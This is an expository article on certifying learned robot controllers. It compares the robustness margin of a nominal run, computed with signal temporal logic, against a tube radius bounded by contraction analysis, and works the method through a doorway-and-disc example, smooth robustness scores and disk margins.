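# Robustness margins and reachability guarantees for learned controllers

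## What a certificate of task success claims

A learned controller, or policy, maps a robot's observations to motor commands. It is a function fit to data, usually a neural network. After training it, engineers run it to see whether the robot does the job. One successful run proves little about the next, in which the floor may be slicker, a sensor may read a little high, or the robot may start two centimeters further left. These differences slightly alter the network's inputs and commands. A *certificate* of task success is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the robot will succeed despite such changes, either in every run or with at least a stated probability.

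Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory. The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with later commands and disturbances, determines what happens next. For a wheeled robot, these might be position, heading and speed. The controller and the physical system running together form the *closed loop*, in which each command depends on the current state, and earlier commands helped produce that state. A controller's errors therefore can't be judged one command at a time. An error at step 10 changes the robot's state, so the controller receives a different input at step 11 and may err again. Over a whole run, such errors can die out or accumulate.

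The *nominal trajectory* is the closed-loop run under reference conditions. A *perturbed trajectory* is a run of the same closed loop with a different start, an error in the policy, new task parameters, or disturbances. A *disturbance* is a push on the state, such as wind or wheel slip, that the nominal run leaves out. The *disturbance bound* w is the largest push per step that a certificate allows, and it must be fixed in advance.

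### A doorway and a disc

Suppose a robot has to drive through a doorway and stop inside a disc painted on the floor of the next room. This is a *reach-avoid task*: enter a goal region without first touching a forbidden one. In the nominal run the robot comes no closer than 0.15 m to the door frame and stops 0.12 m inside the edge of the disc. (Treat the robot as a point, or measure from the nearest part of its body.)

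The smaller of those two numbers, 0.12 m, is the *robustness margin*. The robot would still clear the frame and end in the disc if its position at each moment shifted by less than 0.12 m in any direction.

Suppose also that someone has proved that the robot stays within 0.10 m of its nominal position under any disturbance within the bound. The region around the nominal trajectory that contains all these runs is a *tube*, and 0.10 m is its radius. The distance is measured to the nominal position at the same moment, which is stricter than requiring the robot to stay near the nominal path. A robot that follows the path perfectly at half a meter per second, but one second late, is half a meter from its nominal position.

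### The test and its proof

The margin exceeds the radius, so every disturbed run succeeds. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, put the general rule this way: if all of a system's runs stay δ-close to the nominal one, and the nominal run satisfies its specification with robustness ε > δ, then all the runs satisfy it. (Their δ is a distance. Further on, δ stands for a probability of failure.)

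The proof needs only the triangle inequality, the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Write x(t) for the nominal position at time t, y(t) for the position in some disturbed run, and d for distance. Let b be any point where the robot must not be at time t. During the drive, b can be any point of the door frame. At the moment of stopping, it can also be any point of the floor outside the disc. Then

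d(x(t), b) ≤ d(x(t), y(t)) + d(y(t), b),

and therefore

d(y(t), b) ≥ d(x(t), b) − d(x(t), y(t)) ≥ margin − radius > 0.

The disturbed robot stays a positive distance from every bad point, so it never reaches one. In the example, it stays at least 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 m from the frame and stops at least 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 m inside the disc.

The argument does not depend on neural networks or robots. All the difficulty is in obtaining the two numbers, the margin and the radius. Both must use the same notion of distance. A margin in meters of floor cannot be compared with a radius that mixes meters and meters per second until one is converted into the other.

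Designers can also allow for the tube before planning. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), a planner shrinks the safe region and the goal by the cross-section of the tube, then looks for a nominal plan that stays within the smaller region and reaches the smaller goal. In the doorway example, this thickens the frame by 0.10 m on all sides and reduces the disc's radius by 0.10 m. The planner also reserves part of the command range so that the robot can correct for disturbances.

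### If the radius is 0.13 m

Now let the tube be slightly wider, 0.13 m, and keep everything else. The margin is still 0.12 m, and the test fails.

Every disturbed run still clears the door frame by at least 0.02 m, because the frame is 0.15 m from the undisturbed path and the tube allows a deviation of at most 0.13 m. The proof no longer guarantees that the robot stops inside the disc, since it allows a stop 0.01 m outside. This gap may arise only because the proof uses one deviation bound for the whole run. If the bound is 0.13 m at the doorway but falls to 0.08 m by the time the robot stops, checking each moment separately restores the full guarantee, because the margins of 0.15 m at the door and 0.12 m at the disc both exceed the bounds there.

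A final radius of 0.13 m does not establish that the robot will miss, because the test is sufficient for success but not necessary. The radius is an upper bound on the deviation, and provable bounds are often much larger than any deviation that occurs. The direction of the push also matters. If the disc has a radius of 0.5 m, the nominal robot stops 0.38 m from its center. A sideways push of the full 0.13 m leaves the robot about 0.10 m inside the edge, and an inward push moves it farther from the edge. Only a push within about 26 degrees of straight outward moves it outside the disc, and the allowed disturbances may be unable to produce one.

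*Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap in a learned policy that flies a simulated racing drone through gates. The paper applies the margin test with half the width of the gate opening as the margin. The rigorous radius was larger than the half-width of every gate, including the widest at 1.0 m, so the test certified nothing. The drone still passed 26 of 30 gates, and missed four, on combinations of track and gate size that were absent from its training data. A failed test leaves open whether the controller will succeed, and showing that it can fail requires a failing run.

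Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, found a related gap in the condition that would justify the tube. They trained a neural network to steer a robot back to a reference trajectory, together with a mathematical condition that guarantees convergence wherever it holds. In their experiments, the condition failed at some states, but all the simulated runs still converged.

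### Three claims that sound alike

"This controller is safe" can stand for at least three different statements, and much confusion about certificates comes from swapping one for another.

The margin test establishes the worst-case claim that the robot succeeds if it starts in the permitted region and no push exceeds w. This covers every allowed sequence of pushes, including the one an adversary would pick to do the most harm, and it requires no assumptions about which sequences are likely. Its weakness is that it guarantees nothing when either condition is not met. For example, if a passer-by kicks the robot harder than w and the robot fails, that doesn't refute the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover pushes that large.

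A probabilistic claim states that a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the *risk level* δ is the permitted probability of failure. The claim only has meaning for a specified distribution of starts and disturbances. At δ = 0.01, a particular gust of wind could make the robot fail every time it occurs, provided it occurs in at most 1% of runs. The bound applies to each run separately, so the probability that 100 independent runs all succeed could be as low as 37%.

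Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a bound of this kind for robot arms that imitate demonstrations. A run fails if the arm's position error reaches a distance r at any step up to step T. (Seo calls r the radius of a "success tube"; in the terms used here it is a margin.) The probability of failure is at most

2n(T + 1) · exp(−r² / (2nΓL)),

where n is the number of joints, Γ measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies command errors into position errors, and L is an upper estimate of the policy's mean squared command error. Doubling the margin quadruples the exponent, which is a handsome return. The factor in front is less friendly. For six joints and 100 steps it equals 1,212, so the bound stays above 1, and is therefore empty, until r²/(2nΓL) passes about 7.1. The derivation also assumes that command errors are independent from step to step and average out to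 zero, which a policy with a persistent bias would violate. And the estimate L itself holds only with some probability over the draw of the training data. Two probabilities are thus in play, one over runs and one over training sets, and a reader of such a certificate should ask for both.

Another way to bring in chance is to let the margin itself vary. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, assign a margin to each random run and then measure the risk that it comes out small or negative, with risk measures of the sort that banks use. (STL is signal temporal logic, a formal language for tasks with regions and deadlines.)

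An observed success rate is the simplest of the three. It reports that the robot succeeded in k of n test runs. Using it to estimate the probability of success in future runs requires a statistical argument and the assumption that those runs will resemble the tested ones. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026), which places a supervisor with formal guarantees over learned robot motions, reports 300 trials without a violation of the limits on position, velocity and input acceleration. If the trials are independent, this result alone is compatible at 95% confidence with a violation rate of up to about 1%. Any stronger claim has to rest on the formal argument. A robot can also respect all these limits and still fail the task, because the paper counts a run as successful only if the robot reaches the goal region in time and without collisions.

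The worst-case claim can give a lower bound on the success rate. If it holds, and at most 1% of runs contain a start or a push outside the allowed range, then at least 99% of runs succeed. The worst-case claim does not follow from any success rate below 100%. Which claim a buyer should want depends on the job. An average over random disturbances is of little use against an adversary or a wind that always blows from the same side. For a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a box, a well-founded 99% success rate may be more useful than a worst-case proof that covers only disturbances too small to matter.

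### From simulation to learned controllers

The idea of certifying many runs from one dates from 2006, well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Engineers then had simulation, which takes little compute but covers one run at a time, and formal verification, which covers all runs but scales badly to systems with continuous states. In *Verification Using Simulation*, Girard and Pappas (2006) combined the two. They used a function that bounds how far apart two runs can drift, so one simulated run also accounts for every run that starts close enough to it. A finite number of simulations can then cover a whole region of starting states.

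The number of simulations needed depends on the margin. If a robot may start anywhere along a one-meter line and each simulation covers starts up to 0.05 m on either side, ten simulations are enough. If each covers only 0.01 m on either side, fifty are needed, and with more state variables the count grows much faster. For linear systems, Girard and Pappas proved an upper bound on the number of simulations in terms of the distance between the reachable states and the unsafe ones. Verification takes few simulations when a system is comfortably safe or clearly unsafe, and many when it is borderline.

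Their result covered only one kind of task, staying out of an unsafe set. In the same year, *Temporal logic verification using simulation* (Fainekos, Girard and Pappas, 2006) extended it to tasks with order and timing, such as "reach A, then B within two seconds". The method computes a "tube of robustness" around the simulated run and checks that the neighboring runs stay inside it. This is the general form of the margin test in the doorway example.

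*Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan, 2013) extends the method to nonlinear systems that switch between modes. The user supplies a *discrepancy function*, which bounds the distance between two runs given their initial distance and the elapsed time. The bound need not shrink over time, so the method also handles runs that drift apart. Every answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is correct, and the procedure always finishes when some envelope around all the system's runs is safe. It may run forever if the system is safe with no margin.

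All this work derives the bound from the equations of the closed loop, which is hard to do when the loop contains a neural network. Sun and colleagues found that the available exact solvers could not handle networks of the size they used. They instead checked the convergence condition on a grid of states and bounded how fast it could change between grid points, but their estimate of that rate was so pessimistic that the check usually needed a huge number of points. A learned policy also makes errors, which are hardest to bound in states its training data never covered, and a disturbance is likely to push it into such states. Both problems make the radius hard to bound. The margin is easier to compute because it depends only on the task and one recorded run.

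## Measuring the margin of the nominal run

A recording of the nominal run is a list of times and positions that either satisfies the task or doesn't. We can get a length instead by replacing each check of whether the robot is inside a region with its distance from the region's boundary. Fainekos and Pappas call this distance the *depth* when the point is inside, and put a minus sign in front of it when the point is outside. The result is the *signed distance*. Its sign shows whether the robot is inside the region, and its size is how far the robot would have to move to change that.

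### The reach-avoid margin

Suppose the robot arrives at time t. It must then be in the goal at t, and outside the forbidden region at every moment up to t. A displacement smaller than its depth at t can't move it out of the goal, and one smaller than its least clearance so far can't put it in the forbidden region. The run therefore tolerates any displacement below the smaller of these two numbers. The task leaves the arrival time open, so the most favorable one counts:

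margin = max over t ≤ T of min( depth of x(t) in the goal, least clearance of x(s) over all s ≤ t ),

where T is the time limit.

In the doorway example, the robot drives straight at 0.48 m/s, passes the frame after 4 seconds, and reaches the edge of the disc after 8 seconds. It then brakes at a constant rate and stops half a second later.

| Time | Depth in the disc | Least clearance so far | Smaller of the two |
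|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | −2.88 m | 0.97 m | −2.88 m |
| 4 s | −1.92 m | 0.15 m | −1.92 m |
| 8 s | 0 m | 0.15 m | 0 m |
| 8.25 s | 0.09 m | 0.15 m | 0.09 m |
| 8.5 s | 0.12 m | 0.15 m | 0.12 m |

The margin is the largest entry in the last column, 0.12 m. The clearance column records the smallest clearance so far, so it can't rise when the robot drives away from the frame. If the robot drove on to the center of the disc, where its depth would be 0.5 m, the margin would rise to 0.15 m and stay there.

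The maximum over arrival times matters when a robot keeps moving after it completes the task. Suppose the robot continues until it is 0.30 m inside the disc but only 0.08 m from a cabinet. Counting that moment as the arrival would give a score of 0.08 m. The margin is still at least 0.12 m, because the robot had already completed the task before it came near the cabinet.

A single number also understates the margin at most moments of the run, so a test that fails with it can pass when each moment is checked separately. Yuan, Quartz and Liu (2024), in *Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Time-Varying Robustness*, let the margin vary with time, requiring that every run that stays within ρ(t) of the nominal one at each time t succeed. With arrival fixed at 8.5 seconds, the doorway robot has a margin of 0.97 m at 2 seconds, about eight times its margin at the stop. A controller that has to stay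 within 0.12 m throughout may slow down or take corners cautiously for no benefit.

### Signal temporal logic

Most tasks involve more than reaching one region and avoiding another. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for writing such tasks as formulas. The simplest formula is a *predicate*, a condition h(x) ≥ 0 on the state, where h might be the signed distance to a region. Larger formulas combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which each apply over a time window.

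Each rule for building a formula comes with a rule for computing a number, the *robustness value* ρ, at time t:

- predicate h(x) ≥ 0: ρ is h(x(t))
- not φ: −ρ(φ)
- φ and ψ: the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- φ or ψ: the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- always φ, between a and b from now: the minimum of ρ(φ) over that window
- eventually φ, between a and b from now: the maximum of ρ(φ) over that window
- φ until ψ, between a and b from now: the maximum, over times t′ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the minimum of ρ(φ) from t to t′

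A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it does not. A value of zero is inconclusive, because a point on the boundary of a region may or may not belong to it. The reach-avoid task is "outside the forbidden region until inside the goal", and applying the last rule to it gives the margin formula above.

Lindemann and colleagues give a fuller example. A hospital robot must deliver something in region A between times 1 and 2, then reach region B within one more time unit, and stay out of regions C and D, where people may be working, until time 3. Of six trajectories, one cuts through D and scores −0.15, one grazes D and scores 0.01, and the other four all score 0.25. Trajectories that look quite different can get the same score because the minima and maxima keep only the value of one condition at one instant.

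### The value and the true distance

The margin test requires the *robustness degree*, the distance from the nominal run to the nearest run that fails. Here, the distance between two runs is the largest gap between them at any one time, so the robustness degree is the radius of the widest tube around the nominal run that contains only successful runs.

Computing the degree directly requires the set of all failing runs, which is rarely practical. For a finite recording, Fainekos and Pappas describe a procedure that goes through every way of marking each predicate true or false at each sample. With two predicates and 100 samples, there are 4¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. The robustness value can be computed from the recorded run alone, which is why work on learned controllers such as *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses it instead.

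The substitution is safe if each predicate's h is a signed distance. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the value of a successful run then never exceeds its degree. The two are equal for formulas that use only "and" and "always", with "not" applied only to predicates.

An "or" in the requirement can make the value smaller than the degree. Suppose a quantity stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Its depth in each interval is 1, so the value is 1. But together the intervals cover everything from −2 to 2, so the degree is 2. Fainekos and Pappas also give a more extreme case, in which the quantity must be at least 0 or at most 0. Every number satisfies this requirement, yet the value is 0 when the quantity stays at 0. The same problem arises when a robot is parked on the boundary between two adjoining goal tiles, and merging the tiles into one region before measuring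 depth fixes it.

"Until" contains a maximum over arrival times, so it can also open a gap between the margin and the exact degree, but it does not for a task with one goal region and one forbidden region. Let ε be any length slightly above the margin, and let t be the first moment at which the clearance drops below ε. Before t, the depth in the goal was always below ε, since otherwise the margin would have been at least ε. The run therefore fails if the robot is displaced out of the goal whenever it is there before t, and into the forbidden region at t, and no displacement exceeds ε. If the clearance never drops below ε, displacing the robot out of the goal throughout is enough. The doorway robot's 0.12 m is therefore its exact degree. The failing run in this argument may include jumps that no robot could make, so the real robot may tolerate somewhat more.

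### When the scaling is wrong

Engineers often write predicates with whatever function is convenient. Its sign is right, but its size may have little to do with distance. The lower bound then survives only if h changes no faster than the state moves:

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) gives the general result. If moving the state by a distance d changes each h by at most L·d, the robustness value also changes by at most L·d, because minima and maxima never amplify differences. A failing run has a value of at most 0, so a run with value ρ is at least ρ/L away from every failing run. When L is above 1, the raw value can overstate the margin, and dividing by L corrects this.

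The value of a predicate function can exceed the distance to the predicate's boundary. One example is x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0, from *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016). At the point (1, 0) the function equals 2, but the boundary is only √2 ≈ 1.41 away. Someone who compared a tube radius of 1.5 with 2 would conclude that the predicate holds throughout the tube, but a push of 1.5 straight toward the boundary lowers the function to −0.12, and the run fails. Dividing the function by √2, the length of its coefficient vector (1, −1), gives the distance to the boundary.

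Squared distances cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. For a circular goal of radius 2 m, a programmer might write h = 4 − r², where r is the robot's distance from the center. A robot 0.12 m inside the edge then scores 0.47, nearly four times its distance from the edge.

A margin's name doesn't reliably identify which of the two numbers it is. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), for example, uses "robustness degree" for a value computed from real-valued predicates. Before comparing a published margin with a tube radius, a reader should check which number it is and how the predicates are scaled.

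### Deadlines

Suppose the doorway robot must be in the disc within 10 seconds. The spatial margin treats lateness as displacement, so a one-second delay counts as 0.48 m for most of the drive. This is four times the margin, even though the delayed robot still arrives one second before the deadline.

*Time robustness* measures tolerance in time instead. In the definition used in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021), a predicate's value at time t is the number of steps for which it keeps its current truth value, with a minus sign if it is false. Counting backward from t measures how late the run may be, and counting forward measures how early. The usual minima and maxima then combine the predicates' values into a value for the formula. In the paper's example, one condition holds at steps 3, 4 and 5 and fails at step 6, so its forward value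 at step 3 is 2. Another holds at steps 3 and 4 and fails at step 5, so its value is 1. At step 3, "both" therefore has value 1, the minimum, and "either" has value 2, the maximum. A positive value again proves that the formula holds, but zero is inconclusive. In the same example, "either" has value 0 at step 5, where it is true, and at step 7, where it is false.

The doorway robot enters the disc at 8 seconds and stays, so it can be up to 2 seconds late. It keeps its full 0.12 m margin only if the delay is 1.5 seconds or less, so reporting "0.12 m and 2 seconds" would be misleading. With a delay of 1.75 seconds, the margin is 0.09 m. With a delay of 2 seconds, the robot is only at the edge of the disc when time runs out, and the slightest push makes it fail.

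The central point of Schön and Lindemann's *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (2026) is that measuring the largest tolerable displacement and delay separately overstates how much of both a run can tolerate together. They instead report the whole trade-off curve, which contains every pair of tolerable displacement and delay in which neither can grow unless the other shrinks. One way to trace such a curve is to fix the delay, find the largest tolerable displacement, and repeat for other delays.

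Treating time as another state coordinate would not achieve this. A given delay barely alters a slowly changing signal but can completely alter a fast one, so there is no fixed conversion between seconds and meters. Schön and Lindemann also let each coordinate have its own delay, as happens when sensors' clocks disagree, which can change the path's shape as well as its timing. If the east reading lags behind the north reading, a recorded right-angle turn moves sideways, possibly into a wall.

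### Motion between samples

A recording contains a robot's positions only at separate instants, and the robot can clip an obstacle between two of them. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives an example in which the path crosses an obstacle but every recorded point lies outside it, so the sampled robustness value is positive.

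Fainekos and Pappas account for motion between samples with a bound E on how far the state can move in a given time. If Δ is the sampling interval, the continuous run's value differs from the sampled one by at most E(Δ), provided the task's time limits fall on sampling instants and the recording is long enough. (The rule for "until" also needs a small adjustment.) At 0.48 m/s, ten samples per second give a bound of about 0.05 m, so a sampled value of 0.12 m guarantees at least 0.07 m. With two samples per second, the bound is 0.24 m, which is larger than the sampled value, so no positive margin is guaranteed. Also, if no sample falls between seconds 1 and 2, the requirement "always in the corridor between seconds 1 and 2" comes out true for any run.

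This correction is stricter than a reach-avoid task requires. The robot has to be in the disc at only one instant, which can be a recorded one, so only the clearance needs correcting. At ten samples per second, every moment of the drive is within half an interval of a sample, and the robot moves at most 0.024 m in that time. The clearance is therefore at least 0.126 m, and the margin is still 0.12 m.

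A planner can include this allowance when it constructs the trajectory. Yuan and colleagues build trajectories from smooth curve segments and limit the acceleration a on each segment and the spacing of the points that shape it. Each segment then stays within ⅜·a·Δ² of one of its endpoints, where Δ is the segment's duration. Halving Δ cuts this allowance to a quarter, whereas an allowance based on speed alone falls only by half.

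### Speed and mixed units

The doorway robot is supposed to stop in the disc, but the margin so far measures only its position. A robot that crosses the same spot at full speed would have the same margin of 0.12 m. The requirement to stop therefore needs a condition on speed, with a tolerance. If the condition requires a speed of exactly zero, any error violates it, so the margin is zero.

If a speed below 0.05 m/s counts as stopped, the nominal robot has 0.05 m/s to spare because it comes to rest. It also has 0.12 m to spare in position. The margin is the smaller of these two amounts, but comparing them requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which one is smaller. If 0.10 m and 0.02 m/s each count as one unit, the spare amounts are 1.2 in position and 2.5 in speed, so position is the bottleneck and the margin is 1.2. Changing the speed unit to 0.10 m/s reduces the spare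 amount in speed to 0.5, which makes speed the bottleneck and the margin 0.5.

A sensible way to scale the errors is to divide position errors by the tube's half-width in position and speed errors by its half-width in speed, then take the larger result as the distance. This avoids having to choose a separate conversion between meters and meters per second. With this distance, a margin above 1 means that the nominal run passes the test in both position and speed.

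### Smooth and averaged scores

Planners and training algorithms often try to maximize the robustness value, but its minima and maxima make it difficult to optimize. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that only the most critical condition at the most critical instant affects the value. This gives gradient-based algorithms very little information. Researchers have proposed many substitutes, but some are no longer lower bounds on the margin, and some don't even have the right sign.

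A common smooth stand-in for the maximum of m numbers is

(1/k) · log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)),

which approaches the true maximum as k grows. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, note that it always errs upward. Suppose a robot misses its goal by 1 cm at both of the instants that count. The true maximum is −0.01. With k = 10 the formula gives about +0.06, and a failed run looks like a success.

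Gilpin and colleagues replace this maximum with an average of the numbers weighted by e^(k·aᵢ), which can never exceed the largest number. For the minimum, they keep the logarithmic formula with its signs reversed, which underestimates the true minimum. The combined score never exceeds the robustness value, so it is still a lower bound on the margin if the predicates are properly scaled. But the smooth minimum of 100 numbers can be too low by log(100)/k, which is 0.46 m at k = 10. Keeping that error below 1 cm requires k above 460, where the function bends nearly as sharply as the original.

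Averaging over time loses more information about the margin. Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum in "always" with a mean, so the optimization takes much less computation. The mean can be positive when the condition fails at some instant, so they add constraints that force the plan to satisfy the task, but the plan may still have no margin. In their water-tank example, the level has to stay at or above 1 during two time windows. The plan that maximizes the ordinary value has a robustness degree of 0.215. The plan that maximizes the mean has a degree of 0 because a tiny disturbance at 216 seconds makes it violate the requirement, although it withstands larger disturbances between 150 and 200 seconds than the other plan does. Lindemann and Dimarogonas suggest the ordinary value for safety-critical systems and the mean where the constraints are soft.

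Mehdipour and colleagues designed an average that always has the correct sign. It uses an arithmetic mean for "eventually" and a geometric mean for "always", on signals rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) presents an earlier version for sampled signals, which also normalizes its score so that requirements on signals with different scales can be compared. A positive score proves success, but its size does not measure the distance to failure. If a condition scores 0.5 for nine-tenths of a window and 0.01 for the rest, "always" scores about 0.44, even though the run comes within 0.01 of failure.

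An engineer can still optimize whichever of these scores works best in training, then compute the ordinary robustness value of the finished run and put only that number in the certificate.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

Control engineers already use "margin" for how much a feedback loop can change before it becomes unstable. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's response can strengthen or weaken, and the *phase margin* is the extra lag it can take, expressed as an angle. Aviation regulators commonly state robustness requirements in these terms. A loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable under a tiny change in both gain and phase. The *disk margin* covers such simultaneous changes, using one parameter, α, for their size and another, σ, for their skew.

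Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train neural networks that provably have a chosen disk margin. Their method alternates between a training step that improves the reward and a correction step that replaces any network that can't be certified with a nearby one that can. With α = 0.5 and σ = 0, their formulas guarantee stability when the strength of the commands is multiplied by any factor between 0.6 and about 1.67.

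The disk margin gives a strong guarantee about the loop's stability, meaning that the system settles back to its resting point, but it does not account for obstacles such as a doorway. A robot whose controller has an excellent disk margin will still scrape the door frame if its nominal path runs along the frame. Conversely, a robot can clear every obstacle by a meter in one run while the loop is close to instability, because nothing pushes it during that run. The disk margin has more to do with the radius of the tube, because the effects of small pushes die out slowly or grow when the loop is close to instability.

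## Computing the tube radius

Let e_t be the distance between the nominal run and a perturbed run at step t. Suppose the closed loop shrinks that distance by a factor λ in each step, and a disturbance then adds at most w. So

e_{t+1} ≤ λ·e_t + w.

If the runs start at most δ₀ apart, they are at most λδ₀ + w apart after one step and λ²δ₀ + λw + w after two. After t steps the bound is

r_t = λ^t·δ₀ + w·(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ),

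and this r_t is the tube radius. The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second is the sum of all the pushes, each faded according to its age. (At λ = 1 nothing fades and the second term is simply t·w.)

With w = 0.01 m and no initial error, the radius depends on λ as follows:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.99 | 0.096 m | 0.63 m | 1.0 m |
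| 1 | 0.10 m | 1.0 m | none |
| 1.05 | 0.13 m | 26 m | none |

After ten steps the four loops are hard to tell apart, so it is hard to predict a long run from a short test. The first row gives the 0.10 m tube of the doorway example, which fits inside the 0.12 m margin with only 0.02 m to spare. In a long run the radius stays below 0.12 m only if λ is below about 0.917, so someone who estimates λ as 0.90 when it is actually 0.92 will certify a tube that is too narrow. The formula is even more sensitive when λ is near 1, where an increase from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the limit to 2 m.

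The limit w/(1 − λ) assumes that every push points the same way. In a one-dimensional loop with λ = 0.99, steady pushes of 0.01 m, such as those from a side wind, produce a deviation of 1 m. Independent pushes that average zero and have the same typical size produce a typical deviation of about 0.07 m.

### Where λ comes from

The crudest way to get λ is to bound how much the physics and the policy can each amplify a difference in their inputs, and combine the two bounds. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) shows that the resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. This method ignores the signs of the two effects. If the physics alone would enlarge an error by 5% per step and the controller subtracts 15% of it, the true factor is 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.90. Without the sign, the factor becomes 1.05 + 0.15 = 1.20,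 which gives a tube radius of about 4,000 km after 100 steps.

*Contraction analysis*, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced to control theory in a 1998 paper, keeps the signs. It compares two runs that are very close together. Let J(x) be the closed loop's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. A tiny displacement δx between the runs at state x becomes J(x)·δx one step later. Suppose J(x) shrinks every displacement by at least the factor λ at every state x.

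That is enough for runs a finite distance apart. When the closed loop moves every point on the straight line between the two current states forward one step, the line becomes a curve joining the two next states. Each small piece of the line shrinks to at most λ times its length, so the whole curve is at most λ times as long as the line. The straight distance between the curve's ends can't be longer than the curve, and adding a push of at most w to one end gives the one-step inequality. The argument uses J at every point of the line, not only at the two states where the runs are.

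*Incremental input-to-state stability*, which David Angeli developed in 2002, is a more general property of the same kind. It requires that

distance at step t ≤ β(δ₀, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far),

where β fades to zero over time and γ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with it. The formula for r_t is the special case β = λ^t·δ₀ and γ = w/(1 − λ). Jouffroy and Fossen (2010), in *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory*, present contraction as a step-by-step way to establish this sort of stability. The "disturbance" can also be the difference between two policies' commands, which is how Tu and colleagues bring a learned policy's error into the bound.

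The general definition covers loops that have no λ below 1. Tu and colleagues study a family that includes

x_{t+1} = x_t − η·x_t³/(1 + x_t²) + η·u_t,

where η is a small step size and u is the disturbance. Near zero the restoring pull is almost nothing, so small errors hardly shrink. A steady disturbance of 0.01 moves the resting point to about 0.22, and a disturbance ten times smaller still moves it to 0.10. A tube exists, but reducing the disturbance buys much less than the linear formula would suggest.

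The stability must also be incremental. Ordinary input-to-state stability guarantees that a run settles near a resting point, but runs that end in the same place can still move far apart along the way. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in the plane. At each step the state moves a little closer to the origin and also rotates, counterclockwise in the right half of the plane and clockwise in the left. Every run ends at the origin. But with a shrink factor of 0.99 and a rotation of 0.1 radians, two runs that start just to either side of the point one unit below the origin are 1.7 units apart after 15 steps. A robot that can pass a pillar on either side behaves in much the same way, so knowing that it always reaches its goal does not justify a tube.

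### Changing the ruler

Plenty of well-behaved loops fail the contraction test in ordinary distance. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses a two-variable system in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −x₁,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁².

Both variables decay, but x₁ feeds into x₂. Where x₁ is larger than 1, a small difference in x₁ between two runs can widen their gap in x₂ faster than the decay brings them together. So the distance between the runs can grow for a while, even though all runs converge to the origin.

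A *contraction metric* fixes this by measuring distance differently. It assigns a matrix M(x) to each state and takes the length of a small displacement δx there to be √(δxᵀM(x)δx). In Preciado's example, a constant M with 12 and 1 on the diagonal is enough. It multiplies differences in x₁ by √12, about 3.5, so that their decay outweighs the growth they cause in x₂. In this metric, lengths shrink at a rate of at least 0.4 per unit of time wherever both variables are between −2 and 2.

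In general, the condition for a rate c is

Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2cM,

where J is now the matrix of derivatives of the state's velocity, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the run, and "≤" means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, the squared length of every small displacement falls at a rate of at least 2c, so its length falls at a rate of at least c.

The tube follows in a few lines. Let a and b be lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of M over all states, let D be the greatest speed at which the disturbance can push the state, and let R(t) be the weighted length of the shortest path between the nominal and perturbed states. Contraction shrinks R at rate c, while the disturbance drags one end of the path and adds at most √b·D per second:

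dR/dt ≤ −cR + √b·D, so R(t) ≤ e^(−ct)·R(0) + √b·(D/c)·(1 − e^(−ct)).

This is a weighted length, and the margin is an ordinary one. A path's weighted length is at least √a and at most √b times its ordinary length. Converting R(0) and R(t) gives

distance at time t ≤ √(b/a) · [ e^(−ct)·δ₀ + (D/c)·(1 − e^(−ct)) ].

Sun and colleagues prove essentially this bound for their learned controllers. Apart from the factor √(b/a), it has the same form as the recursion, with e^(−ct) in place of λ^t. The factor comes from converting distances into the new metric and back, and it can be large. In discrete time, Tu and colleagues get √(b/a)/(1 − √ρ), where ρ is the factor by which *squared* length shrinks per step. Reading ρ as λ makes the tube too narrow. For example, ρ = 0.81 means λ = 0.9 and a gain of 10, not 5.3.

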